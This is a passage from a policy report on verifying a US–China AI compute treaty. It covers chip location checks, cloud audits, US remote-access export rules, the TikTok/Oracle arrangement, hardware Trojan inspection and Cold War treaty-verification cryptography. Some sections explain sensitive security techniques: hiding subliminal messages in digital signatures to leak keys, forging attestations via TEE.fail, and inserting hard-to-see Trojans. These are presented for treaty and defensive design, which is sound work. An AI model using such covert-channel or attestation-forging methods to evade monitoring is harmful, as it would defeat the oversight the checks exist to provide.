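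The landmark servers would have to be close to the chips. Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 km apart, so a server in one city could at best show that a chip in the other was within about 11,000 km. To confirm that a chip is within 50 km, a server has to get a reply from it within half a millisecond. American-owned servers would therefore have to be near Chinese data centres, and Chinese-owned servers near American ones.

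Neither security service would welcome this. The host country could reduce the risk of spying by putting its own filter between the foreign server and the data centre and letting through only short messages in an agreed format. The filter would add a little delay, but the host would have good reason to keep it fast, because slow replies would weaken its proof of compliance.

The registry could also hide most sites' addresses until they were to be inspected. Each government would hand over a *cryptographic commitment* for each site, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing the address later but doesn't reveal it. The fingerprint would have to be computed from a long random number as well as the address. Otherwise the other side could compute fingerprints for every known data centre and look for matches. Before an inspection, the government would disclose the address and the number,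 and the other side would check that they matched the fingerprint.

### What would stay unequal

Equal numbers of servers wouldn't give the two countries equal control of the keys. If Nvidia or an American agency kept copies of the secret keys in Nvidia's chips, it could use a computer in Malaysia to impersonate a chip in Guizhou and make it look as if China had moved the chip. China could do the same with Huawei's keys, but American data centres have few Huawei chips to impersonate. Each side could also use copied keys to hide that it had moved its own chips. Having each chip generate a new key after delivery, with both sides watching, would partly solve the problem, but China would still have to trust the circuit that generated the key.

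Location checks also miss unregistered chips, which may give China an advantage. China will make more of its chips domestically, and the United States would have to depend on Chinese records or on spies to learn about them. TSMC makes most American-designed chips in Taiwan, outside both countries' direct control, though Beijing would still have trouble getting TSMC's records.

Beijing would also have trouble registering chips already smuggled into China, because doing so would admit to the smuggling and the serial numbers could help American investigators trace the sellers. But leaving those chips out would violate the treaty from the start. An amnesty might solve this, but Congress would have to tolerate it while passing laws against the same trade.

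Military chips would be the hardest to include in the registry. A list of where a country keeps its AI chips could also be used to choose targets for sabotage or attack. Even without exact addresses, repeated pings could show a large group of chips leaving a commercial data centre and reappearing near a military base. Both countries would face this risk, but China would face more of it wherever its armed forces used American-designed chips, because an American company would have made the keys and might also have data on the chips. The United States would not face the same added risk, because the Pentagon does not run its AI on Huawei chips.

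Exempting military sites would protect them, but a government that wanted to cheat would then cheat there. The treaty could instead let a chip at a sensitive site prove only that it was within a large agreed zone. The landmark servers would have to be at least a few hundred kilometres from the site, and the check would reveal much less.

Mail-in inspection might be more useful here, although CSET ranks it below pings for catching smugglers. The verifier would pick registered military chips at random, and the owner would bring them to a neutral site within a few days. This would show that the owner still had the chips without revealing where they normally ran. It wouldn't show what the chips had been used for, so the two governments would probably still need to cap the number of chips each could keep at secret sites.

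## Audits of cloud computing and who sees the results

A location check can confirm that a chip is in its declared data centre, but not what it is computing or for whom. A company that rents out its chips already knows some of this, because it has to bill its customers. A cloud audit would use the provider's records, and perhaps its access to the machines, to check whether customers are keeping to an agreement. The largest cloud providers are American, so companies subject to American courts and regulators would initially hold many of these records.

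### What a provider can record

The least intrusive audit covers only customers' names, payment details, network addresses and corporate owners. It would expose some front companies but would reveal nothing about the customers' computing.

Billing records can show that a customer rented too little computing power to reach a treaty limit. Suppose a treaty required safety tests for every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a customer rented 1,000 Nvidia H100s for 30 days. Each H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training, so together they could do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. The bill alone would show that the customer couldn't have reached the limit on these chips. It wouldn't show what the customer had rented elsewhere, so auditors would have to combine the records of several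 providers, which they can do only if customers are reliably identified.

A provider can also make a fair guess at the type of work a customer is running. Training a large model keeps all the chips exchanging data in step for weeks, while a chatbot's load rises and falls over the day as people use it. The provider can see these patterns in power use and network traffic without reading the customer's data. But a customer could disguise them with dummy work, and an honest customer might not want a rival to know when its next big training run began.

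The most intrusive audit examines the code and the model. On an ordinary rented machine, the provider controls the underlying system and could copy what is in memory, though contracts and internal controls normally forbid it. This is the worst leak an AI company could suffer, because anyone who copies the model's parameters has the product. Reading the code also would not always reveal what it does. Baker and colleagues list checking deliberately obscured code among the unsolved problems.

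### American rules on remote access

Until November 2026, the US government controlled exports of advanced chips much more tightly than remote use of them. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion by the export-control agency BIS that export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy advanced chips, but it could rent the same chips from a nearby data centre without one. BIS confirmed the licence requirement in May 2026 guidance, described in CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

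In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based largely on an executive order that Trump revoked a year later, and the department doesn't appear to have finalized the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), goes further for Chinese customers. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre also needs a licence if it later starts serving such customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final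 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 of them, well below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues would monitor under a treaty.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres with Chinese customers must also identify their end users. BIS had already put a similar condition on the H200s it licensed for China in January. If the buyer planned to rent out the chips, the exporter had to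 name certain foreign users, according to *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see. A data centre that relies on the exemption needs a way to tell a recommender from a language model, and the customer has an obvious reason to call its work a recommender.

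BIS's authority over remote access is disputed. When senators introduced their version of the Remote Access Security Act, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote access. The new rule partly avoids this problem by regulating the supply and use of the hardware instead of the rental itself. The Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access. It passed the House but had not become law by mid-November. The research institute IAPS, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, thinks the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. Two House members introduced a weaker bill in June that would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

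China's foreign ministry called the new rule "long-arm jurisdiction", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are already moving money budgeted for Nvidia chips to domestic ones, partly because of the limits on remote access, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). As Chinese companies leave American cloud providers, those providers' records will cover less of China's computing.

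### Which government can demand the records

American authorities have several ways to get a provider's data. Companies that handle controlled exports have to keep records for five years and show them to BIS on request. Investigators generally need a warrant for customers' stored files. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to American jurisdiction then has to hand over data it controls, even if the server is abroad. A court can forbid the provider to tell the customer. In 2008 Congress created a broader, temporary power for foreign intelligence, Section 702, which let the government make American communications companies help collect foreigners' messages without a warrant for each target. In 2024 Congress extended it to more kinds of companies, and press reports at the time said the change was aimed at data centres.

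An American auditor would have similar worries about Alibaba's cloud. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police and state security bodies collect data. Beijing says it doesn't ask companies to break other countries' laws, but a foreign verifier would have difficulty checking this. Chinese companies have much weaker protection than American ones, which can challenge an order before a judge who doesn't answer to the agency that made it. The American protection might not reassure a Chinese official much, since American judges also approve secret orders.

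Chinese law also restricts what a provider may give a foreign verifier. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A treaty inspectorate might be neither, but few Chinese companies would want to give it data without asking the government first. If approval were given case by case, Beijing could block any audit by not answering the request. Under a treaty, China would therefore need to approve the release of a defined set of records in advance. The United States would need matching legislation, because American providers have no general duty to show their customers' records to Beijing.

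### A Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia

Microsoft and Google are leading the next round of expansion in AI computing in Malaysia, according to *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026), so the country is a realistic setting for an example. Suppose a Chinese AI company rents 1,000 H100s for a month from an American-owned data centre in Johor. This exceeds the new limit, so the provider applies for a licence and gets one.

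| | American provider | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and owners | Knows them from its own checks | Learns them from the licence application | Can ask the company |
| Chips and hours used | Has the exact bill | Sees the planned amount; can demand the records | Has only the company's account |
| Type of work | Can estimate it from power use and traffic | Sees what the application declares; can seek the provider's data | Has only the company's account |
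| Code and model | Could copy them from an ordinary machine | Could get stored copies through a court order | Can press the company to hand them over |

Beijing can learn a lot about its own company, but it can't check what it learns against the provider's records. If Washington accused the company of training a forbidden model in Johor, Americans would hold the main evidence. Article 36 would probably not help, because the data is stored in Malaysia. The Malaysian government could make its own demands on a data centre in its territory, but Beijing would have to rely on Malaysia's goodwill.

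The provider's American customers in the same building might be training larger models, and Beijing would learn nothing about them. A treaty could fix this part of the problem fairly easily by requiring every provider to send both governments the same signed usage records. But only Washington could go back to an American provider for more information.

The records would also need to cover all providers. Under the current rule, the Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of two data centres with different owners and no network link between them. If neither data centre had other Chinese customers, each would be under the limit, although together they would supply 1,400 chips.

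### What confidential computing can hide

Confidential computing could keep the code and the model hidden from the American provider. The Chinese company would rent machines whose main processor and AI chips all support it. It would check the signature on each chip's attestation against certificates from the chip's maker (usually Intel or AMD for the main processor, and Nvidia for the AI chip). It would also compare the attestation's contents with the maker's published values. It would send the key that decrypts its model only after both checks passed. A court order to the provider would yield encrypted files, because the provider wouldn't have the key.

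Auditors could use confidential computing to run tests on a secret model. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) suggests that a company could also use it to prove facts about the model's general architecture or its safeguards. Aarne would extend such proofs to a whole data centre by adding tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls, which outsiders could check. The components partly exist, but Aarne points out that an agreement would have no precise standards to refer to.

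The provider would still see the customer's name, the hours, the power use and the amount of traffic. The customer would also depend on the chipmakers. It can compare the chip's report with the expected values on its own computer instead of using Nvidia's online service, but the certificates and the expected values still come from Nvidia. If Nvidia issued a genuine certificate for a fake chip, perhaps under a secret government order, a computer imitating a protected chip would pass every check. The Chinese company would then send its decryption key to the people it was trying to keep out. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has done this, but a Chinese customer couldn't rule it out by examining the certificate.

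Nvidia can also revoke certificates, which it needs to do when a key leaks. A revoked chip would keep running, but auditors would have to stop accepting its reports. Under a treaty, Nvidia could therefore make a compliant Chinese data centre fail its audit. Requiring both governments to approve a revocation would prevent this, but a stolen key would stay valid until both approved.

The provider may also be able to attack the machines without the chipmakers' help, because they are in its building. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted keys that let them forge the processor's signed reports, and showed that an attacker could then pass off an unprotected Nvidia chip as a protected one. Guards and cameras that both sides trust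 would make such an attack harder, which is one argument for running audits in a neutral facility.

### TikTok and Oracle

The US government has had to decide whether to trust a Chinese company's software under American supervision. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, held data on about 170 million American users and wrote the algorithm that chose their videos. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use its laws to obtain the data or influence which videos users saw.

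In 2022 ByteDance offered a detailed agreement known as Project Texas. A separate American subsidiary, with directors subject to US government approval, would control American users' data, and the American software company Oracle would store it. ByteDance would still design the app, but Oracle would inspect the source code and build the app and its updates from it, so that users got the code Oracle had checked. The agreement also openly included a kill switch, which would let the US government order TikTok to shut down in the United States if it broke certain terms.

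Washington still rejected ByteDance's proposal. The Justice Department told a federal court that TikTok's source code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated reviewing it would take three years. Meanwhile, engineers in China would keep changing the algorithm, and some data would still go to ByteDance. Officials doubted they could detect violations, so the power to shut TikTok down gave them limited reassurance. ByteDance had also hurt its case by admitting in December 2022 that employees had improperly obtained data on American journalists.

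In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement. In January 2026 a joint venture with a majority-American board took over TikTok's American data and algorithm. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and the Emirati company MGX, each took 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. Oracle stores the data and reviews the code, much as ByteDance had proposed in 2022. The venture is retraining the algorithm on American users' data under a licence from ByteDance. Some members of Congress questioned whether this complied with the law, which bans cooperating with ByteDance over the algorithm. Beijing also had a say, because it had put such algorithms under export controls in 2020.

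Washington thus accepted Oracle's audits alongside a change of ownership but not instead of one. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask why they should trust American chips in Chinese data centres on easier terms. One difference is that the United States could get almost everything Project Texas offered by forcing a sale, whereas neither government can make the other sell its AI industry. Treaty software could also be much easier to review than TikTok. A program that runs one agreed test on a model might need only a few thousand lines of code, and both sides could forbid any change to it without a joint review. The chip running the program would be no easier to review, because it has billions of transistors and only one side designed it.

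## What inspection can show about hidden functions in a chip

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that even a rich state probably can't prove a finished AI chip has no backdoor without ruining the chip. But a buyer can look for a backdoor, and some checks would make tampering risky.

A *hardware Trojan* is a malicious change made to a chip during its design or manufacture. It might leak secrets or shut the chip down. Ordinary factory tests are bad at finding Trojans because they check whether the chip does what it should, not whether it also does something else. A Trojan can also stay inactive until the chip receives a particular input, and nobody can test every input.

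### Reviewing the design

Engineers describe a chip in code. Software turns the code into a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, a map of every shape the factory will print. A backdoor in the code ends up in every chip, so a reviewer who can read the code has a chance of finding it before production starts.

Nvidia would have to show its most valuable secrets to a country that is trying to replace its products. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from chip companies and their governments. Baker and colleagues point out that thieves have reportedly taken many of these secrets already, so disclosing them might do less harm than it seems.

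Reading the design code might not settle whether a chip has hidden functions either. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used AI tools to examine an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. In their tests, the module that receives configuration commands passed 30 of 31 requests on to other parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission. The other request went to an unused address. This may be harmless, because another part of the chip might block unauthorised senders first, but a reviewer would need the design of the whole chip to know. A deliberate backdoor could also take the form of a missing check, which the designer could call a shortcut or a mistake.

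For small designs, engineers can also prove mathematically that the circuit obeys a stated rule, such as that a secret key never reaches an output, but the proof covers only the rules that somebody thought to state.

Reviewers also have to confirm that the layout matches the code they read. They could rerun the design software, but Baker and colleagues cite an Amazon estimate that it uses 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design, and it may not produce the same layout twice. They could instead work backwards from the layout to the circuit.

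### Comparing a finished chip with its design

An inspector can check whether the manufacturer altered the design by comparing a finished chip with the layout. This is difficult for a leading AI processor, which has tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers. The inspector photographs each layer with an electron microscope, then strips it off to reach the next, which destroys the chip. X-rays would leave the chip intact, but *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) notes that X-ray methods either need a particle accelerator or can't show enough detail.

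Pictures of one chip also can't show for certain what the next chip contains. Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two advanced chips are identical, so a factory could mix altered chips with clean ones. To do this, it would normally need at least one extra mask (the stencil that carries the circuit pattern), which somebody would have to make and load into the machine.

The best public test of this kind of inspection comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023). It used four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, which the industry names in nanometres (smaller numbers mean finer features). One team made ten changes per chip, adding four logic cells (the small standard circuits from which designers build a chip) and replacing six others. The other team searched for the changes without knowing where they were.

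Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that the first team couldn't alter existing chips, so it altered the design files instead. The inspectors ground and etched away the back of each chip, took thousands of pictures of the lowest layer and matched them to the files. A program then looked for logic where the files showed only filler, and for cells that didn't look like others of the same type.

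| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

Finding 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells is impressive, and a cleaner laboratory would reduce the false alarms, 161 of which came from dust or debris. But these chips were tiny. The 28 nm chip covered just under 1 mm², while an H100 processor covers about 814 mm². At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph one layer of an H100, which TSMC makes with a much finer process than 28 nm.

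More equipment would shorten the inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping several copies of the chip down to different layers and photographing them at the same time, or examining only the part that handles security.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same pictures with a better method and found all the changes, including the three that the original team had missed. But five pairs of cells with different functions looked identical in the 28 nm pictures, a problem that better software can't fix. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each. In a small processor that they designed but didn't manufacture, swapping two or three lookalike cells gave every program the full privileges of the operating system. More sensitive microscopy might tell the cells apart, but it would be expensive to use on a whole chip. Designers could avoid the lookalikes at little cost, and a treaty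 could require them to.

Some alterations may be even harder to see. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) lists several demonstrations of Trojans that a factory could insert, including one from 2013 by Becker and colleagues that was almost invisible to inspection.

Making the layout harder to alter doesn't fully work either. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totaling 23 designers tried to protect 7 nm layouts against three attackers. Even the best layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

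Sensors built into a chip might allow it to be inspected without destroying it. *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, a University of Waterloo thesis, describes small timing circuits that correctly separated clean 28 nm devices from those with a standard test Trojan. Such sensors could help a designer who distrusts the factory, but a Chinese buyer who distrusts the designer would have to trust the designer's sensors as well.

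More fundamentally, all these image comparisons rely on the original design being trustworthy, as Puschner and colleagues assume. If Nvidia had put a backdoor in the layout itself, a chip that TSMC built correctly would match the layout perfectly, and the comparison would not reveal the backdoor.

### The case for older chips

Simple chips with large features are much easier to check. Harack and colleagues say that inspectors can reliably image single-layer chips from much older generations, and cite published photographs of individual logic gates in Intel's Pentium, a processor from the 1990s.

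Such chips are far too slow to train a modern AI model, but a device that checks signatures or records power use doesn't need to be fast. Negotiators could therefore put the functions that both sides have to trust on old, simple chips and treat the AI processor as suspect. Under some other proposals, both countries would design the trusted processor together. Others, such as *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, are meant to work without mutually trusted chips.

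### Packaging and firmware

After packaging, another company mounts the processor and its memory on a circuit board. The parts are much larger at this stage, so X-rays can reveal an extra component without damaging anything, but they won't show whether a part of the right size and shape contains an altered circuit. The memory stacks are chips too, so inspecting their circuits raises the same problems as inspecting the processor's.

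Once a module has passed inspection, nobody should be able to swap it unnoticed. Harack and colleagues mention that a chip can be identified cheaply by sticking glitter on it and photographing the random pattern. This could also help with China's fear of tampering during the H200's detour through the United States, if Chinese staff applied the glitter in Taiwan and compared the photographs on arrival. The comparison would show whether somebody had opened or replaced a module, but not whether it had hidden functions before the glitter was applied.

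Firmware is easier to examine than circuitry because it is data. Inspectors can compute its fingerprint and compare it with that of an approved version. Getting an accurate copy is difficult because the chip's firmware normally reports on itself, and malicious firmware could report the approved fingerprint. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a sample of chips and reading the memory directly. Checking only the first program that runs at startup might be enough, since a genuine one can check the program it loads next, and so on.

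Both sides also need to agree on the approved fingerprints. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides simulate a compliant chip startup together, on hardware that keeps the prover's own code secret, and record the resulting fingerprints. This would avoid relying on Nvidia's published list.

None of these checks can show whether the manufacturer kept a copy of the chip's secret key, or what the next firmware update will contain.

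### How many chips to test

Since detailed imaging destroys chips, inspectors can only do it to a sample. Suppose they pick a fraction *p* of the chips at random, and *n* of all the chips are compromised. Each compromised chip escapes selection with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of picking at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If inspectors destroy 100 chips from a delivery of 100,000, *p* is 0.001 and the test costs $3 million at $30,000 a chip. They have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised chip if 1,000 are compromised, a 95% chance if 3,000 are, and a 1% chance if ten are. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those ten, they would have to destroy about 26,000 chips, worth nearly $780 million.

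This assumes that inspectors recognise every compromised chip they examine. If they recognise only half, as happened with the replaced cells at 28 nm, the 63% falls to 39%. If they can't see the alteration, a bigger sample doesn't help.

The selection also has to be random, because anyone who could influence it would keep chips with hidden functions out of the sample. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes combining random imaging with supervised production and testing by someone other than the manufacturer. An attacker would then have to deceive the supervisors and rig the selection, and would still risk discovery under the microscope.

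Sampling works well when cheating takes many chips. An American verifier might suspect China of disabling the logs on its Huawei chips to hide a large training run. The run would need thousands of chips, and inspectors would have to find only one of them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) estimates how many inspections it would take to catch any run of about 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. A 90% chance of catching it within 30 days of the run ending would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

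Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would read the chips' logs, look for physical tampering and return the chips, so frequent checks for tampering by the chips' owner look affordable. Imaging chips to find Trojans added at the factory destroys them, and destroying 232,000 chips a year would cost about $7 billion at H100 prices, so imaging does not look affordable on that scale.

For a Chinese buyer, the value of sampling depends on the threat. Shutting down a large part of China's AI computing would take many compromised chips, so a modest sample would probably include one. Spying might take only one chip. Harack and colleagues give the example of a group of AI chips that share unencrypted data, where one altered device could give an outsider access to much of that data. If one chip in 100,000 is compromised, destroying 100 to inspect them gives a 0.1% chance of finding it. The data centre's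 operator would do better to restrict what data can leave the building, so that a spying chip cannot send its data out.

### Layered checks and neutral inspectors

If proof is impossible, negotiators need a lower standard that both governments can accept. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the equipment should make tampering evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards try to do, but need not make it impossible. That seems right for violations that need thousands of chips, because even a moderate risk of exposure could deter a government. It is less convincing for espionage, where a government might accept the risk and exposure wouldn't recover the stolen data.

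*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the threats from design through manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. A treaty might require supervised production and detailed imaging of samples for the few chips that sign licences or hold shared keys, and lighter checks for ordinary AI processors.

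Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral third-party verification authorities and ways to share data without exposing companies' secrets. Such an authority could compare Nvidia's chips with their layouts and tell Beijing the result without handing over the layouts. But it would need staff who understand the most advanced chips. Outside China, most such people work in the United States or in places that depend on it for security, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so Beijing would probably want its own engineers in the laboratory.

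## Treaty equipment supplied by one side: test-ban sensors, warhead detectors and Iraq

If nobody can prove that a finished chip has no hidden functions, a treaty has to work with equipment that at least one side distrusts. Nuclear negotiators have had this problem since the early Cold War. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, writes that the United States considered promises to disarm empty without adequate control, while the Soviet Union considered attempts to check military activities before any disarmament "tantamount to espionage".

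Engineers later largely satisfied both sides on seismic sensors but had less success with devices that measure warheads. In Iraq in the 1990s, American intelligence reportedly hid listening equipment in a United Nations inspection system, the kind of spying Moscow had feared.

### Seismic stations for a test ban

In the early 1970s Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on unattended seismic stations to check a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. Stations in the Soviet Union would detect underground explosions and send their readings to the United States. According to Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, engineers would protect the sensors by putting them in a steel tube, lowering it into a borehole and filling the hole with concrete. Any attempt to dig them out would shake the ground, so the seismometers would detect it.

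The readings were harder to protect. The Americans had to know that the Soviets hadn't replaced them with quieter ones, and the Soviets had to know that the station was sending nothing else. The usual military method was to encrypt the whole message together with a secret code. But the Soviets would never have accepted a foreign transmitter whose messages they couldn't read, as Simmons explains in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*. If they had the key, though, they could forge readings. (Gustavus Simmons was a Sandia cryptographer who worked on the problem for nearly two decades.)

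In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station would send its readings unencrypted, followed by a short authenticator computed from all the readings with a secret key. The Americans could repeat the computation to check that nobody had changed the readings. The Soviets could read the data at once, but could check the authenticator for hidden messages only after the Americans gave them the key. By then the station would be using a new key, so the Soviets couldn't use the old one to forge later readings. The Soviets still had to trust the Americans until they received each key, but frequent key changes could shorten that period to roughly the delay on a satellite link.

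Public-key cryptography, which researchers first published a few years later, removed the wait. The station would sign its readings with a secret key and erase the key if anyone tampered with the station. The Soviets would hold a matching public key that could check signatures but not create them. They could hold each message back until they had checked it.

But the Americans still knew the secret key. If they accused the Soviets at the United Nations of a secret test, the Soviets could reply that the Americans had forged the reading, and the Americans could not disprove it. If both sides sealed the station before it generated its own key, nobody would know the key. Sandia also considered a single key to which each party contributed a part. According to Simmons, the logic of such joint schemes was sound, but the parties' distrust of the equipment made them impractical.

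Sandia's answer was to let each party build its own signing device. The readings would pass through an American device, a Soviet one and perhaps one from a third country, and each device would sign them with a secret key known only to its owner. All the parties would hold all the public keys. Forging a reading would require every secret key. The Soviets couldn't discredit an incriminating reading by publishing their own secret key, because the other signatures would still hold. Even if all the other parties conspired against them, the Americans would still know which readings were genuine, though they couldn't prove it to outsiders.

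The devices didn't even need to use the same algorithm. A later Sandia paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, concludes that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes a similar approach to AI, in which each side distrusts any chip its own country didn't make, even after inspection.

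The Sandia paper assumes that the sensor works and deals only with what happens to the data afterwards. That is fairly safe for a seismometer, because the host can put its own instrument next to the foreign one and compare the readings. Both sides can look at everything, since ground motion isn't secret. A prover would not let a foreign instrument read an AI chip's work so freely, because that work is secret.

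If one side builds the whole station, the other will suspect hidden functions. To address this, engineers proposed "cut and choose", in which one party makes several identical devices and the other takes apart a sample. Cryptography cannot stop the host from cutting the cable, whoever builds the station, because the station is on the host's territory. But the Americans would notice the loss of signal at once and could demand an explanation.

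Another Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations in the network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. China has signed but not ratified the treaty, and it hosts some of the network's stations, so it has accepted monitoring instruments on its territory that report to an international body. This is weak evidence of what else Beijing would accept, because seismic readings reveal much less than monitoring an AI data centre would.

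### The hidden message in a signature

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a scheme the United States was considering in 1978 to let Moscow count 100 Minuteman missiles spread among 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Trucks would move the missiles around at random, sometimes driving empty, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether a missile was there and sign the report, which the Americans would pass to Moscow.

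Simmons realised that the signatures could carry a second message. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives a simple example. In it, a sensor secretly has two signing keys, and signatures made with either one pass the same public check. The Americans see only a valid signature on the agreed message. Moscow knows both keys and can tell which one the sensor used, so the choice of key communicates a 0 or a 1. Simmons called this a *subliminal channel*.

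A sensor that could hide ten bits in its output could reveal to Moscow which silo it was in, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 silos. A Soviet strike would then need to hit only 100 silos instead of 1,000.

Some later signature schemes left much more room, because they use a new random number for every signature. In a scheme by Taher Elgamal, the signature on a message *m* is a pair of numbers, *x* and *y*, that satisfy

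*m* = *ux* + *ry*

The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed large number. Here *u* is the signer's secret key and *r* is a number that should be random, from which the signer also computes *x*. A rigged device instead sets *r* equal to the hidden message. Outsiders can't work out *r* or *u* from the signature, so they see nothing unusual, but an accomplice who knows *u* can solve the equation for *r*. The hidden message can be as long as the open one.

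The accomplice doesn't always need the secret key to read the hidden message. A device can try random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature match the bits it is meant to send. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which a modern chip could make very quickly.

AI chips could have the same weakness. Many devices sign their attestations with ECDSA, a relative of Elgamal's scheme that also uses a random number for each signature. A chip that answers location checks would sign replies regularly. At ten hidden bits per reply, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 26 replies. An AI model is far too large to leak this way, but a spy who had already copied the encrypted model could use the key to decrypt it.

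The history behind the discovery is less certain than the mathematics. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited* (2018) notes that the story depends on Simmons's own account, written about twenty years later, partly from old notes that Simmons no longer understood. One reader of the blog thought Simmons might have confused the Minuteman with the newer MX missile. According to the blog, the National Security Agency (NSA) accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never adopted the scheme, and Simmons said this was because of its cost.

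The simplest remedy is a signature method with no random number, such as the standard form of RSA. Each message then has only one valid signature for a given key, so the device can't hide information in its choice of signature. Negotiators would still have to examine the method, because in Simmons's first example the hidden choice was between two secret keys that the host didn't know about.

Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, found a way to keep the random numbers. The host's own device sits between the sensor and the outside world, multiplies the sensor's random-looking number by one of its own, and later adjusts the sensor's answer to match. This destroys any text hidden in the original number, but the receiver can still confirm that the message is genuine. The host can't forge anything, because it doesn't know the sensor's secret key. The exchange takes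 longer, since the receiver has to send questions and the sensor has to answer them.

Even so, a device could signal by slightly varying when it replies. A host can usually prevent this by releasing messages at fixed intervals. Location checks are an exception, because any delay weakens the host's proof of where its chips are.

### Turning a secret reading into a yes or no

Inspectors who check that a country is dismantling its nuclear weapons need to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector outside the container can identify it. But the full reading might reveal secrets about the weapon's design. Sharing those secrets with a country that has no nuclear weapons would also breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

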